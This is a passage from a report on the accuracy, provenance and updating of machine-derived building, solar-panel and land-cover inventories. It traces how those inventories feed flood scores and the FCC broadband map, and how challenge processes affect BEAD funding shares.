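| ISO 19157 | None | Only through a contract or law |
| UN framework for statistical algorithms | None | No |
| European and British statistics codes | None | Yes, for the statistics they cover |
| EU farm monitoring | None in the regulation itself | Yes, for member states |
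| Swiss land-use statistics | A confidence cut-off for each point | Internal rule of the office |

### Whether AI law applies

An agency might expect AI legislation to fill the gap. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk uses of AI include systems intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The act's preamble describes these components as directly protecting infrastructure or people, such as water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres.

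A map that helps a planner decide where to build a substation next year does not do that, so it probably falls outside the category. It could be included because the act's general definition also covers a component whose failure endangers health or safety, and a wrong map can lead to an overloaded transformer. But an engineer makes several decisions between the map and the accident, and the category is more about running infrastructure than planning it. The case for inclusion would be much stronger if a model's solar estimates went straight into the software that balances the grid. The act regulates AI systems, and an agency that downloads a finished list of buildings may not be using one in the legal sense.

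Even high-risk status would not set a minimum accuracy. The act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes the provider declare that level in the instructions for use.

In the United States, the main rules for the government's own use of AI are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires steps such as testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that safety-critical functions of dams, electrical grids and emergency services qualify. The requirements could apply to a federal agency that ranked neighbourhoods for flood protection directly from an inventory made by a model, but an agency that used the same inventory as one input among several could argue that they do not. The memorandum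 sets no error limits, and it binds only federal agencies, while cities, utilities and grid operators do most of the planning.

For lead pipes, drinking-water law requires digging up a random sample of lines, whether a neural network classified them or a clerk copied their records from index cards.

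## Recording provenance and managing updates

When an American water utility digs up a pipe it had listed as non-lead and finds lead, it must tell the state which method misclassified the line. It can do that only if it recorded the method with the entry. Agencies that plan from lists of buildings or solar panels also need to know how each entry was produced. A test may show that one photograph or one version of a model produced bad entries, and somebody then has to find the other bad entries from that source.

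### What to store with each entry

In a hypothetical county, the inventory lists 60,000 buildings, and 1,900 of them come from an aerial photograph that software placed four metres too far east. If every entry includes the name of its photograph, an analyst can select the 1,900 and move them back in minutes. Otherwise, staff have to compare outlines with the ground to find where the shift begins and ends.

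Here are a good and a poor record for the same house in that county:

| | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | B-20417, kept through every update | none |
| Outline | polygon | polygon |
| Source | county aerial survey, photograph 0731 | none |
| Image date | 14 May 2023 | none |
| Model version | 3.2 | none |
| Score | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Human edits | reviewer moved the outline 3 metres on 2 February 2024; original kept | none |
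| Use | house (tax record) | house |
| Storeys | 2 (model's prediction from height) | 2 |
| Basement | yes (random draw from the share for the block) | yes |

In the poor record, the basement entry looks as reliable as the entry for building use. The good record shows a flood engineer that the basement entry is a guess, so the engineer can ask the owner. The score needs the model version beside it, because a score of 0.91 may correspond to different precision in different versions. Keeping the model's original outline lets the agency measure how often reviewers changed it and whether they introduced errors.

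Users need the image date to tell errors from later changes on the ground, and a publication date can't replace it. The European Environment Agency's catalogue entry *Microsoft Building Footprints* gives the dataset's timeliness as under an hour. This presumably refers to delivery, since the images date from 2014 to 2024.

FEMA's USA Structures has fields for each building's unique identifier, source, image name, image date, production date and validation method, but none for the model version or the score. It also doesn't mark whether a building's use came from a land record or from the "modeled approach" used for some buildings, even though volunteers who checked one Louisiana parish changed the recorded use of nearly a quarter of the structures.

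Microsoft's worldwide footprints are much closer to the poor record. *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints* (Litwintschik, 2026) examines the January 2026 release, which has 1.41 billion records with fields for an outline, a height and a confidence score. Only 344 million have a score and 225 million have a height. Storage is a weak excuse for not recording the source image, since a four-byte image number for every building would add at most 5.6 gigabytes to a dataset of about 113.

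Marking guesses is especially important in the National Structure Inventory, which assigns some attributes at random. The Corps requires a value in each applicable field because the software that uses the inventory can't run without one. An agency with this constraint could publish the probability next to the drawn value, so that users who can work with probabilities could use "30% chance of a basement" instead of "yes".

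A permanent identifier is hard to provide because owners split houses, extend them and replace them on the same plot, and someone has to decide when the result is a new building. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *National Structure Inventory Q&A Session* (2023), identifying structures uniquely across time was the technical obstacle to adding surveyed corrections to the national inventory.

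### What the standards cover

ISO 19115, the international standard for describing geographic datasets, covers lineage, meaning the sources behind a dataset and the processing steps used to produce it. A producer can describe the lineage of a whole dataset or of part of it. For a whole dataset, the producer might state that software extracted the buildings from photographs taken between 2019 and 2023. This helps a user judge whether the dataset suits a purpose, but not find the photograph behind an incorrectly recorded house.

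PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is better suited to single entries. It describes how something was produced by linking entities, activities and agents. For the invented house, photograph 0731 and model 3.2 are entities. The model run is an activity that used both and generated the outline, and the county's mapping office is the agent responsible. The reviewer's edit is another activity, which produced a new outline derived from the old one. An auditor can follow these links back from a bad outline to the photograph, then forward to every other outline made from it. But PROV doesn't specify which facts a producer must record, so a valid record can still lack the image date.

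The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets standards for mapping software, covers an earlier stage, the labelled examples from which a model learns. The current version of its training-data standard, OGC (2026), provides for recording who labelled the examples and how, which images they used, known labelling errors, and ways in which the examples are unrepresentative. It also has a format for listing changes between versions of a training set, but it doesn't describe the buildings that the trained model finds. ISO (2025) published the same standard as ISO 19178-1, and ISO (2026) lists a new text at the final-draft stage. With such a record, an auditor could discover that annotators had ignored grain stores, as they did for Google's African inventory.

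An agency can comply with all of these standards and still publish an inventory in which no building has an image date. To get a fuller record, it has to list the fields it needs in its own specification or in its supplier contract.

### What survives a merge in Overture Maps

Overture Maps combines OpenStreetMap, Microsoft's and Google's building footprints, and several smaller sources, and publishes a new release every month. Its *Buildings Guide* describes the procedure. OpenStreetMap has the highest priority, followed by other community and official data, and machine-drawn outlines fill the remaining gaps. Two outlines match if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5. When they match, Overture keeps the outline from the higher-ranked source unchanged and can add a height from the other. Overture does not allow outlines from different sources to overlap.

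Overture Maps lists the sources for every building, using the fields defined in *SourceItem*. Each source can apply to the whole building or to a single attribute, so a building can have an outline credited to OpenStreetMap and a height credited to Microsoft. USA Structures can't show this distinction. The table shows what a planner can still find after the merge.

| Information | After the merge |
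|---|---|
| Name of the source dataset | Kept |
| Source's own identifier | Optional |
| Score | Optional, and three-quarters of Microsoft's records have none |
| Last update of the source record | Optional |
| Image date | No field |
| Model version | No field |

The update time is easy to mistake for the date of the image. If a volunteer adds a house number in 2026 to an outline traced from a 2012 photograph, the OpenStreetMap record has a 2026 timestamp.

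The listed source can also mislead. Microsoft publishes its footprints partly so that volunteers can add them to OpenStreetMap, which they can do with an editing program called Rapid. Once a volunteer has accepted a Microsoft outline, Overture credits it to OpenStreetMap and gives it top priority. This is reasonable if the volunteer looked carefully at the photograph, but when a volunteer accepts hundreds of outlines at a sitting, machine output is treated as local knowledge, and the OpenStreetMap edit history may be the only record that this happened.

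The overlap rule can also remove real buildings. Litwintschik found at least six Albanian apartment blocks that Microsoft's model had drawn as one. Suppose OpenStreetMap volunteers had traced two of six such blocks. The machine-drawn outline would overlap both, so the merge would leave it out, and the other four blocks would be missing from the map. Overture publishes files that link its buildings to the source records, but only for one-to-one matches. Each traced block would cover at most a sixth of the machine-drawn outline, far below the threshold for a match, so those files would not record the omission.

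Overture Maps advises users to correct errors in OpenStreetMap, and the next release includes the change. This works well for adding or moving a building. Deleting a demolished one is riskier, because an old machine-drawn outline could fill the gap. Overture's guide doesn't mention a list of deleted buildings that would prevent this.

Other merged datasets include less provenance information. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) hosts one with 2.5 billion footprints. According to UNDP's *Google Microsoft Building Footprints as of September 2023* (2023), each footprint is labeled with its source, either Google or Microsoft.

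### From a footprint to a flood score

American flood scores are a good example of how warnings get lost when data is reused, because home buyers see the final product. First Street, a climate-risk company, publishes a score called Flood Factor and a separate estimate of yearly flood damage for individual properties.

Machine-drawn footprints enter these figures in two ways. First, the score depends on the chance and depth of water reaching the outline of a property's largest building, and First Street Foundation (2021) named Microsoft and the mapping company Mapbox as its sources of footprints. Second, the damage estimate also needs the building's value and characteristics. First Street's *A variety of public data sources are used to estimate flood damages* lists the National Structure Inventory or the property-data company Lightbox as the source for these. The Corps had used Microsoft's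 footprints to place the inventory's buildings.

| Step | Warning from the producer | What the next user is told |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's footprints | The age of each outline depends on images taken between 2012 and 2021 | The Corps' 2019 documentation lists the footprints without image dates |
| National Structure Inventory | Attributes are often random, and individual buildings may be wrong | First Street's help page names the inventory but doesn't repeat the warning |
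| First Street's score | Water at the outline may not enter the home, and the score ignores floor height | A buyer who sees only the score learns neither |

Microsoft (2022) published the image warning in the first row after the Corps had written its documentation, so the Corps could not have copied it, though it could have asked for the dates. The loss in the second row is more serious because a reader of First Street's page would reasonably take "building characteristics" to mean facts about the house, when they may include a foundation type that software picked at random.

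Some of the gaps are then filled with data from neighbouring properties. First Street's *Flood Damage Methodology* explains that algorithms estimate missing building data from known characteristics and nearby properties. UrbanFootprint, which also uses the national inventory, fills in a missing value with the median or most common value among neighbouring parcels of the same land use. If this rule were applied to basements that the inventory had assigned at random to 30% of homes, a house with five neighbours would get a basement only when at least three of them had one. The chance of that is about 16%, so the share of basements among the filled-in homes would fall by nearly half, even though everyone involved had followed their own rules.

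Comparing the score with the damage estimate won't necessarily expose an error. Where the Corps' rule has placed a household in a barn larger than the house, First Street scores the property by the same barn. If the barn stands beside a creek, both figures show the home at risk of flooding.

First Street's *The likelihood and depth of water reaching the building footprint* acknowledges that raised homes may have high flood scores and that homes with basements may have low ones. Buyers, however, may see the scores elsewhere. Zillow added First Street's scores to its home listings in September 2024. *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025) reports that Zillow removed them in November 2025 after a California listing service questioned the accuracy of the flood models. According to *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores* (Garza, 2025), the website now links to First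 Street, where buyers are closer to the explanations.

It is less clear how much lenders rely on the score. Zillow called First Street "the standard for climate risk financial modeling", but First Street is its supplier. Financial firms also get machine-drawn building footprints from other sources. ICE, which runs exchanges and sells financial data, cites Microsoft's footprints in notes on its climate data.

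A warning in a separate document reaches later users only if each user reads it and passes it on. A field in each record, such as "basement: random draw", is more likely to reach them because software that copies the table copies the field too. A firm would have to drop the column deliberately to lose it.

### Circular training and circular tests

Registers are convenient for training a model because they supply thousands of free labelled examples. But a missing entry counts as an example of "nothing here", so if a register omits a kind of solar panel, training penalises the model for detecting it.

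In a hypothetical district, 1,000 roofs have panels, but the register lists only 700. Most of the missing 300 have a new type of panel that looks like dark slate. A model trained on the register finds 630 of the listed systems and 30 of the unlisted ones.

| | Scored against the register | Scored against the roofs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 630 of 660, or 95% | 660 of 660, or 100% |
| Recall | 630 of 700, or 90% | 660 of 1,000, or 66% |

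The test against the register overstates recall by 24 points and counts the 30 most useful detections as errors. A manager who raised the cut-off score to remove them would make the inventory worse.

How much missing entries harm a model trained on the register depends on why they are missing. Panels whose records were lost on the way to the register, as seems to have happened in France, look like any others, so the model could still learn to find them. However, the examples wrongly labeled as having no panels would lower its scores. If the missing panels share a visible feature, such as small size or an unusual roof, the model learns to miss panels like them.

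Krikau and Keller, in *Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Segmentation of Photovoltaic Systems*, mapped solar panels in the German state of Hesse. They generated training labels from OpenStreetMap and Germany's official topographic data, and noted that official registers miss entries. Some labels were also too large, misaligned with the panels, or from a different year than the photographs. They judged labels extracted automatically from volunteer maps unsuitable for testing at the level of individual panels, so they relabelled 30 randomly selected image tiles by hand. This is sensible because a model can tolerate some bad labels in training, but a test can't detect a model's errors if the reference labels contain the same errors.

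Tests can also be circular after training, when an inventory and its reference data share a source, as Balogun and colleagues suspect of Overture and some OpenStreetMap references. A tester can use the source names in Overture's provenance fields to score buildings credited to OpenStreetMap separately from those credited to Microsoft or Google, and give little weight to high agreement in the OpenStreetMap group if the reference data also come from OpenStreetMap. Some Microsoft building outlines will still be in the wrong group because volunteers have imported them into OpenStreetMap.

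A published confidence score can have the same weakness. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes one with its National Land Cover Database, and *Annual NLCD Collection 1.2 Land Cover Confidence* (2026) defines it as confidence that a label matches the training data. If the training data label a type of wet meadow as cropland, the map can give every such meadow the wrong label with high confidence. USGS therefore used separate evidence to assess accuracy. Its *Annual National Land Cover Database (NLCD) Collection 1.0 Validation Tables* describe a reference sample of 8,360 places, for which trained interpreters assigned the land cover in every year from 1984 to 2023.

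### When a better model looks like growth

An agency will want to replace its model when a better one appears, but the switch can look like new construction. Suppose a region has 100,000 buildings and nobody builds or demolishes any. If the old model has a recall of 80% and the new one 90%, and neither lists false buildings, the inventory grows from 80,000 to 90,000 buildings, or by 12.5%. Statisticians call a jump caused by a change in method a break in the series.

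A single update can change much of an inventory. Overture Maps' *Overture December 2023 Release Notes* (2023) reports the addition of nearly 1.1 billion Google buildings, some of which replaced Microsoft's. The next month's total was 2.35 billion, according to Overture Maps' *Overture January 2024 Release Notes* (2024), so close to half of the buildings had arrived in one release. Overture Maps raises a building's version number whenever its outline or attributes change, so the number doesn't show whether construction or a new data source caused the change. Microsoft rebuilt its whole dataset in January 2026, and every file has the same upload date. Without identifiers, a user can link old records to new ones only by comparing outlines.

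The remedy is to run both models on the same images. In this extension of the invented example, the region really grows by 2%:

| | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Real buildings | 100,000 | 102,000 |
| Old model | 80,000 | 81,600 |
| New model | 90,000 | 91,800 |

Using either model for both sets of images gives the correct growth of 2%, but comparing the old model's 80,000 for the old images with the new model's 91,800 for the new ones gives nearly 15%. If the agency can't reprocess all the old images, it can run both models on the new ones and divide the new model's total by the old model's. This ratio, 91,800 ÷ 81,600 = 1.125, is a link factor. Multiplying the old total of 80,000 by it gives 90,000, which can be compared with 91,800.

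The agency should publish this overlap for each type of place, because a single link factor can distort local counts. Suppose half of the original 100,000 buildings are in towns, where recall rises from 95% to 96%, and half are in villages with thatched roofs, where it rises from 65% to 84%. The totals are still 80,000 and 90,000, but the towns' count should rise by 1%, from 47,500 to 48,000, and the villages' by 29%, from 32,500 to 42,000. Applying 1.125 everywhere would raise the towns' old count to 53,438, and compared with the new count of 48,000, the towns would appear to have lost a tenth of their buildings.

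Recomputing past counts gives planners a series they can use directly, provided the old images are good enough. If the new model finds only 85% of buildings in older, blurrier photographs, the recomputed starting count is 85,000 and growth appears to be 8% instead of 2%. Checking a random sample of places at both dates would reveal this error. The agency also needs to keep the superseded release, since an auditor can't judge a decision made in 2022 from figures recomputed in 2026.

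### The break in the American land-cover record

The National Land Cover Database went through such a change in October 2024. The older series, now called Legacy NLCD, covered nine dates between 2001 and 2021. According to USGS (2026), it relied on older statistical models, and people were more involved in making the final maps. The new series, Annual NLCD, uses a chain of deep-learning models.

USGS recomputed past years for the new series, whose first release covered every year from 1985 to 2023. USGS's *Annual NLCD Collection 1.2 Now Available* announces an extension to 2025. USGS's *Why are there discrepancies between my previous Legacy NLCD data results* warns that differences between the old and new series may come from the change of method, and that users should compare years only within one release. The same rule applied within the old series, where a 2001 map from one release was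 not comparable with a 2021 map from another.

To avoid further breaks, the agency has committed to keeping the core algorithms stable through all Collection 1 releases. USGS's *Annual NLCD Lengthens Land Cover Record* reports that when the agency added 2024, it also revised one of the six products for 2020 to 2023 to keep the series consistent. The old maps remain available in an archive, according to MRLC, the consortium of federal agencies behind the database.

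This is close to good practice, but the independent accuracy assessment came out only in July 2025, about nine months after the new maps. Until then, planners using the maps had the agency's warning about the break but no published measure of whether the new series was more accurate.

Because both series cover 2021, a county can measure the break between them. If the old map shows 12,000 hectares of developed land in 2021 and the new one shows 13,500, the 1,500-hectare difference comes from the method, since the land was the same. If a plan set a development limit using the old map, planners need that figure before they test compliance with the new one. A change of method at USGS may also appear later on the Agriculture Department's crop map as an apparent change in woodland or pasture, because the department takes its training labels for non-farm land from this database.

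## Letting people contest entries when funding depends on them

Some addresses in an inventory will be wrong even if an agency samples it before adopting it, records where each entry came from and replaces the model when a better one appears. A sample might show that a list misses 5% of a county's homes, but not which ones. The people who live in those homes can identify the errors, and they have a reason to report them once funding depends on the list. A household missing from a list of homes without internet may never get a connection, and its state may get a smaller grant. A false entry can cause a family to be taxed for a swimming pool it doesn't own.

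### The parts of a challenge process

A challenge process lets outsiders contest single entries and obliges the agency to answer. Its designers have five things to settle:

| Part | What to decide | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whom to tell, and how | People affected never learn that the list exists |
| Evidence | Which photographs, bills or records count | Only firms with mapping staff can file |
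| Burden of proof | Who loses when the evidence is thin | People have to prove things they cannot know |
| Deadline | When filing closes, and whether that is before the money goes out | A correct challenge arrives too late to matter |
| Correction at source | Who changes the master list | The next release brings the error back |

The burden of proof is the hardest part of a challenge process to set fairly. A resident can use a photograph and a tax bill to show that a house exists, but can't easily show that a company's cable stops short of the road. The company has a map of its cables, so it should have to prove that it offers service at the house.

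### How the American list of homes is made

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes a National Broadband Map with two layers (Marques, Marwell and colleagues, 2024, *Are We Up to the Challenge?*). The first lists every home and business where a company could install a fixed internet connection. The second records the service that each internet provider claims to offer at each location. A location is "unserved" if no provider offers at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. A home can benefit from funding only if it is on the first layer and the second shows poor service there.

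A contractor, CostQuest, builds the location list, known as the Fabric, and updates it every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC’s New Broadband Fabric Now Governs High-Cost Program Oversight* lists its inputs as aerial and satellite images, address databases, and land and tax records. The images are the source of machine-derived data, and the other inputs are administrative records. CostQuest told the same outlet that no single dataset was enough (Broadband Breakfast's *CostQuest Describes How It Handles Unexpected Hurdles*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reached that conclusion in 2021. Each location becomes one point inside a building's footprint, under a definition that FCC (2022) restates.

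Early users found boulders listed as buildings. Solar farms and the temporary camps of the Burning Man and Coachella festivals can also be mistaken for places that need internet. CostQuest told Telecompetitor that it improved its machine-learning and statistical models, and that its staff checked over 120,000 square miles by eye and adjusted "exclusion zones" by hand. Such zones remove boulders, but a badly drawn one would also remove any real cabin inside it.

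### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose two states each have 100,000 unserved homes and share a $1 billion fund in proportion to the number of homes each has on the list.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Unserved homes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Recall of the list | 95% | 80% |
| Homes listed | 95,000 | 80,000 |
| Grant | $543 million | $457 million |

State B loses about $43 million, and State A gains the same amount. If the list had included 80% of the homes in both states, each would have received its correct half, so only the difference in recall matters. With fifty states of this size, one at 80% and the others at 95%, the state at 80% would lose 15.5% of its grant, compared with State B's 8.6%, and each of the others would gain only 0.3%. In a ranking with a cut-off, like those for flood protection, errors change the results mostly near the cut-off, but in a shared fund every missing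 home affects how much each state receives.

In 2021 Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) and required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to divide the money among the states using the FCC's map. After a minimum for each state, most of the money was divided by each state's number of unserved locations. Benton Institute's *[Update] Adding Unserved Locations with the Latest FCC Broadband Map Data* explains that a further 10% was divided by the number of locations that were expensive to serve, in areas where at least 80% of locations were unserved. Because of that threshold, a small error in the map can exclude a whole area. An area with 100 homes, 81 of them unserved, qualifies. If the list misses ten of the unserved homes, it shows 71 of 90, or 79%, and none of the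 area's homes count toward that 10%.

Before NTIA announced in June 2023 how the funding would be divided, the second version of the list added about 3 million locations and removed about 2 million, according to Fierce Network's *FCC updates national broadband map to resolve 4M challenges*. Outsiders' bulk challenges had led to only 122,000 additions, according to Light Reading. If both figures describe the same update, those challenges produced about 4% of the additions, and nearly all the rest came from CostQuest's revision of its data and models.

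The deadlines help explain why. The list of locations used to divide the funding included bulk challenges only up to mid-November 2022, Telecompetitor reports, while people could dispute providers' claims of service from 18 November until 13 January 2023. Broadband Breakfast's *12 Days* reports that many states thought the January deadline applied to both kinds of challenge. Many asked for more time, and the FCC refused. In March, members of Congress asked the agency to update the list every month instead of every six months. After the May update, Vermont's broadband office said that 2,700 of the 8,100 challenges it had won were still not on the map.

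The November 2023 version, five months after the division of funds, added more than 800,000 locations, according to an FCC letter to a congressman. Many of these probably had good service already, and additions spread evenly across the states would not have changed any state's share. The national total is therefore not enough to determine which states lost money.

### Who files and who wins

The best figures concern challenges to providers' claims of service. Marques and colleagues analysed 3,690,772 challenges published between November 2022 and January 2024, which covered 2.4% of the country's locations. Challengers won 69%, lost 16% and withdrew 15%.

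Most of those wins came without a ruling. *Red is Sus* (2024), a study of unreliable claims on the map, reports that the FCC decided 276,409 challenges for the challenger and 590,976 for the provider. Challengers therefore won only 32% of the cases the agency judged. Providers presumably conceded their weakest claims and contested the ones they could defend, so neither 69% nor 32% measures the accuracy of the whole map.

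The effort was very uneven, as a selection of states from Marques and colleagues shows:

| State | Challenges | Share of locations challenged | Challenges won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 954,487 | 75% | 83% |
| Virginia | 816,262 | 22% | 50% |
| Florida | 232,155 | 2% | 7% |
| New Mexico | 188,575 | 18% | 86% |
| Maine | 129,732 | 15% | 29% |
| Louisiana | 205 | 0.01% | 80% |
| Alaska | 45 | 0.01% | 89% |

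Nebraska and Virginia account for 48% of all challenges, while twelve states and territories had fewer than 100 each. Nearly all of Nebraska's challenges disputed the speeds that wireless companies claimed to offer. So many similar filings suggest an organised campaign with data behind it, since individual residents would have raised a mixture of complaints. Filing many challenges did not guarantee success. Half of Florida's were against copper lines, and more than four in five challenges of that type failed nationwide.

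A low number of challenges may reflect good records rather than neglect. North Dakota had 19 challenges and Louisiana had 205, but we can't tell from these counts which state had more errors. A successful challenge also didn't always make a home eligible for funding, since another company might still have claimed to serve it.

Contesting the location list itself is hardest for small places. A county that wants to contest many entries must first sign a licence with CostQuest and then work through data files, according to the FCC's *Fabric Challenge Starter Kit*. Access is free (FCC's *Fabric FAQs*), but someone has to do the matching. The licence also restricts outside checks. *Red is Sus* could report results from the list only as county totals, so it could not include a map of doubtful points.

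In GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026), three of twelve programme participants, including a local and a tribal government, said that bulk challenges were too burdensome. So did three of eight other interviewees, mostly trade associations. One participant gave up because the process required separate information for every location, although a map of the area's coverage was available. Interviews with twenty organisations can't show how common this is, and the FCC says that it accepts many kinds of evidence. But the tribal government complained that filing was difficult, so a low number of challenges from tribal land would be poor evidence that the list is complete there. The FCC accepted GAO's recommendation to work directly with smaller communities and providers.

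Challengers also find wrong entries more easily than missing ones. A footnote in the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) counts 2,673,550 locations where somebody had contested an existing entry, and 644,558 added after a challenge. The comparison is rough, because the first figure includes unsuccessful challenges and corrections to details such as the number of flats at an address, while the second includes only successful challenges. Still, anyone who opens the file can see a point on a boulder, whereas finding a missing house means comparing the file with the ground or with another list.

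Since April 2025 the list has also determined how many locations some subsidised carriers must serve. FCC (2026) reminded carriers in one large programme that they had until 1 September 2026 to contest entries for the December version. A carrier gains by removing a boulder wrongly listed as a building, which it would otherwise have to connect, but it has much less reason to report a remote farmhouse missing from the list.

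Together, these biases can make the division of funds less fair even as the list gets more accurate. In the invented example, State A has a mapping office and finds 4,000 of its 5,000 missing homes. State B has one part-time employee, who finds 2,000 of its 20,000. The list now lacks 19,000 homes instead of 25,000, but State B's share of listed homes falls to 82,000 out of 181,000, so its loss grows from $43 million to $47 million.

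Sampling could correct how the money is divided without finding every home, because the grants depend only on each state's total. If checks on the ground put State B's recall at 80%, the corrected total would be 80,000 ÷ 0.80 = 100,000. If the sample measured recall to within three percentage points, State B's grant would be within about $10 million of the correct $500 million. Doing this for BEAD would probably have required a change in the law, because Congress had tied the division to the map. Even with a corrected total, a family would still need its own entry on the list to get connected.

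### BEAD and the map in late 2026

By the end of August 2026 NTIA had approved the plans of all 56 states and territories. The plans cover 3.79 million locations and $18.19 billion of construction, less than half of the original fund (Neenan, *With all BEAD Plans Approved*, 2026). Roughly $21 billion is left over, which NTIA's head credits to new rules favouring the cheapest technology over fibre (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). In a state with money left over, an undercount in 2023 may not have limited construction. It could still matter if states are allowed to spend the remainder on other things, because a smaller grant leaves a smaller remainder. NTIA had not yet issued rules on that.

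The states had also run their own challenge processes before choosing providers, as NTIA required. Residents could not file directly. In Alabama they had to go through a local or tribal government, a nonprofit organisation or an internet provider, according to the state agency ADECA. Karras and Santorelli (2025) found in *Understanding the New BEAD Map* that the results of these processes listed 59% fewer eligible locations. Some of the locations no longer listed had probably gained service or a place in another programme by then, so the drop does not measure mapping errors.

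In September 2026 NTIA opened another round for unserved homes that earlier plans had left out, either because the map had changed or because a provider in another programme had defaulted. One of Alaska's senators said the round could make over 5,000 more locations there eligible. Researchers at New York Law School put the national number of remaining eligible locations at 1,041,099 (Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*), including underserved locations, which the new round doesn't cover.

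*States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the states received their lists on 6 November and have about three months to collect and decide challenges. The rules favour removal. The law firm Lerman Senter says that objectors have 30 days to show that a listed home already has service or will get it, and that nobody may add a home at this stage. A family that the list had missed would have needed a challenge accepted earlier. A challenge filed by the September deadline would have added the home to the December version of the FCC's list, probably too late for this round. *Nation's Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round*, by the law firm Maynard Nexsen, adds that there is no rebuttal stage and that NTIA can reverse a state's decision.

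Each state's extra money is the average cost per location in its approved plan multiplied by the number of homes added. The national average is about $4,800, so a state at that average would get $24 million for 5,000 added homes. Homes that earlier rounds missed are often remote. If the 5,000 homes cost $12,000 each to connect, the state would be $36 million short. Maynard Nexsen also points out this risk.

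Since a rule change in May, the FCC no longer has to notify internet providers of challenges to the location list behind its map, or let them respond while it prepares the next version. It argued that responses would slow the six-monthly update, and that other parties had later contested only 0.4% of the challenged existing entries and 1% of the added ones. Those low rates are weak support for the decision, because companies rarely contest a change they haven't noticed, although the monthly data files do list the challenges.

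NTCA (2026), which represents rural providers, complained in July that many entries were missing or mislabelled and that some providers overstated their coverage without penalty. GAO had found in 2025 that the FCC had never assessed whether its accuracy checks were sufficient. In August the Senate passed a bill that would require the FCC to review its mapping. POTs and PANs' *Senate Passes Bill for Broadband Mapping* (2026), a post on a broadband consultant's blog, calls this too little, too late, because states are already awarding grants. That criticism is fair for BEAD's main round, but the list will continue to influence other subsidies.

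### The French pool letters

The financial incentives are reversed when the French tax administration uses its image model to look for undeclared swimming pools. An owner loses money from a false entry and gains from a missing one. Press reports in 2022 put the software's early error rate at about 30%, partly because it mistook solar panels for pools.

Even so, more than 94% of owners agreed that their pool was taxable, since officials had checked each detection before writing to them. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 detections, 300 of them false, officials who caught nine in ten of the false ones would send 730 letters, of which 30, or 4%, would be wrong. The true rate of wrong letters may be somewhat higher than the rate of disputes, since some owners may find it easier to pay a small tax bill than to contest it.

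The French process handles notice and burden of proof well. The office makes a specific claim about one address, backs it with a photograph, and asks the owner, who knows whether it is correct. The process can't find pools that the model missed, because their owners have no reason to write in.

An American family missing from the broadband list has a strong reason to write in but gets no letter, because the agency has no address for it. A state could reach such families by writing to addresses from a different list, such as electricity customers whose meters match no entry. In the invented State B, suppose the electricity companies have records for 98% of the unserved homes, and the map misses a fifth of those homes, or 19,600. If a third of those households replied, the state would find about 6,500 missing homes, more than three times as many as its part-time employee did. Homes without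 electricity would still be missing from both lists, and someone would have to look for them in person.
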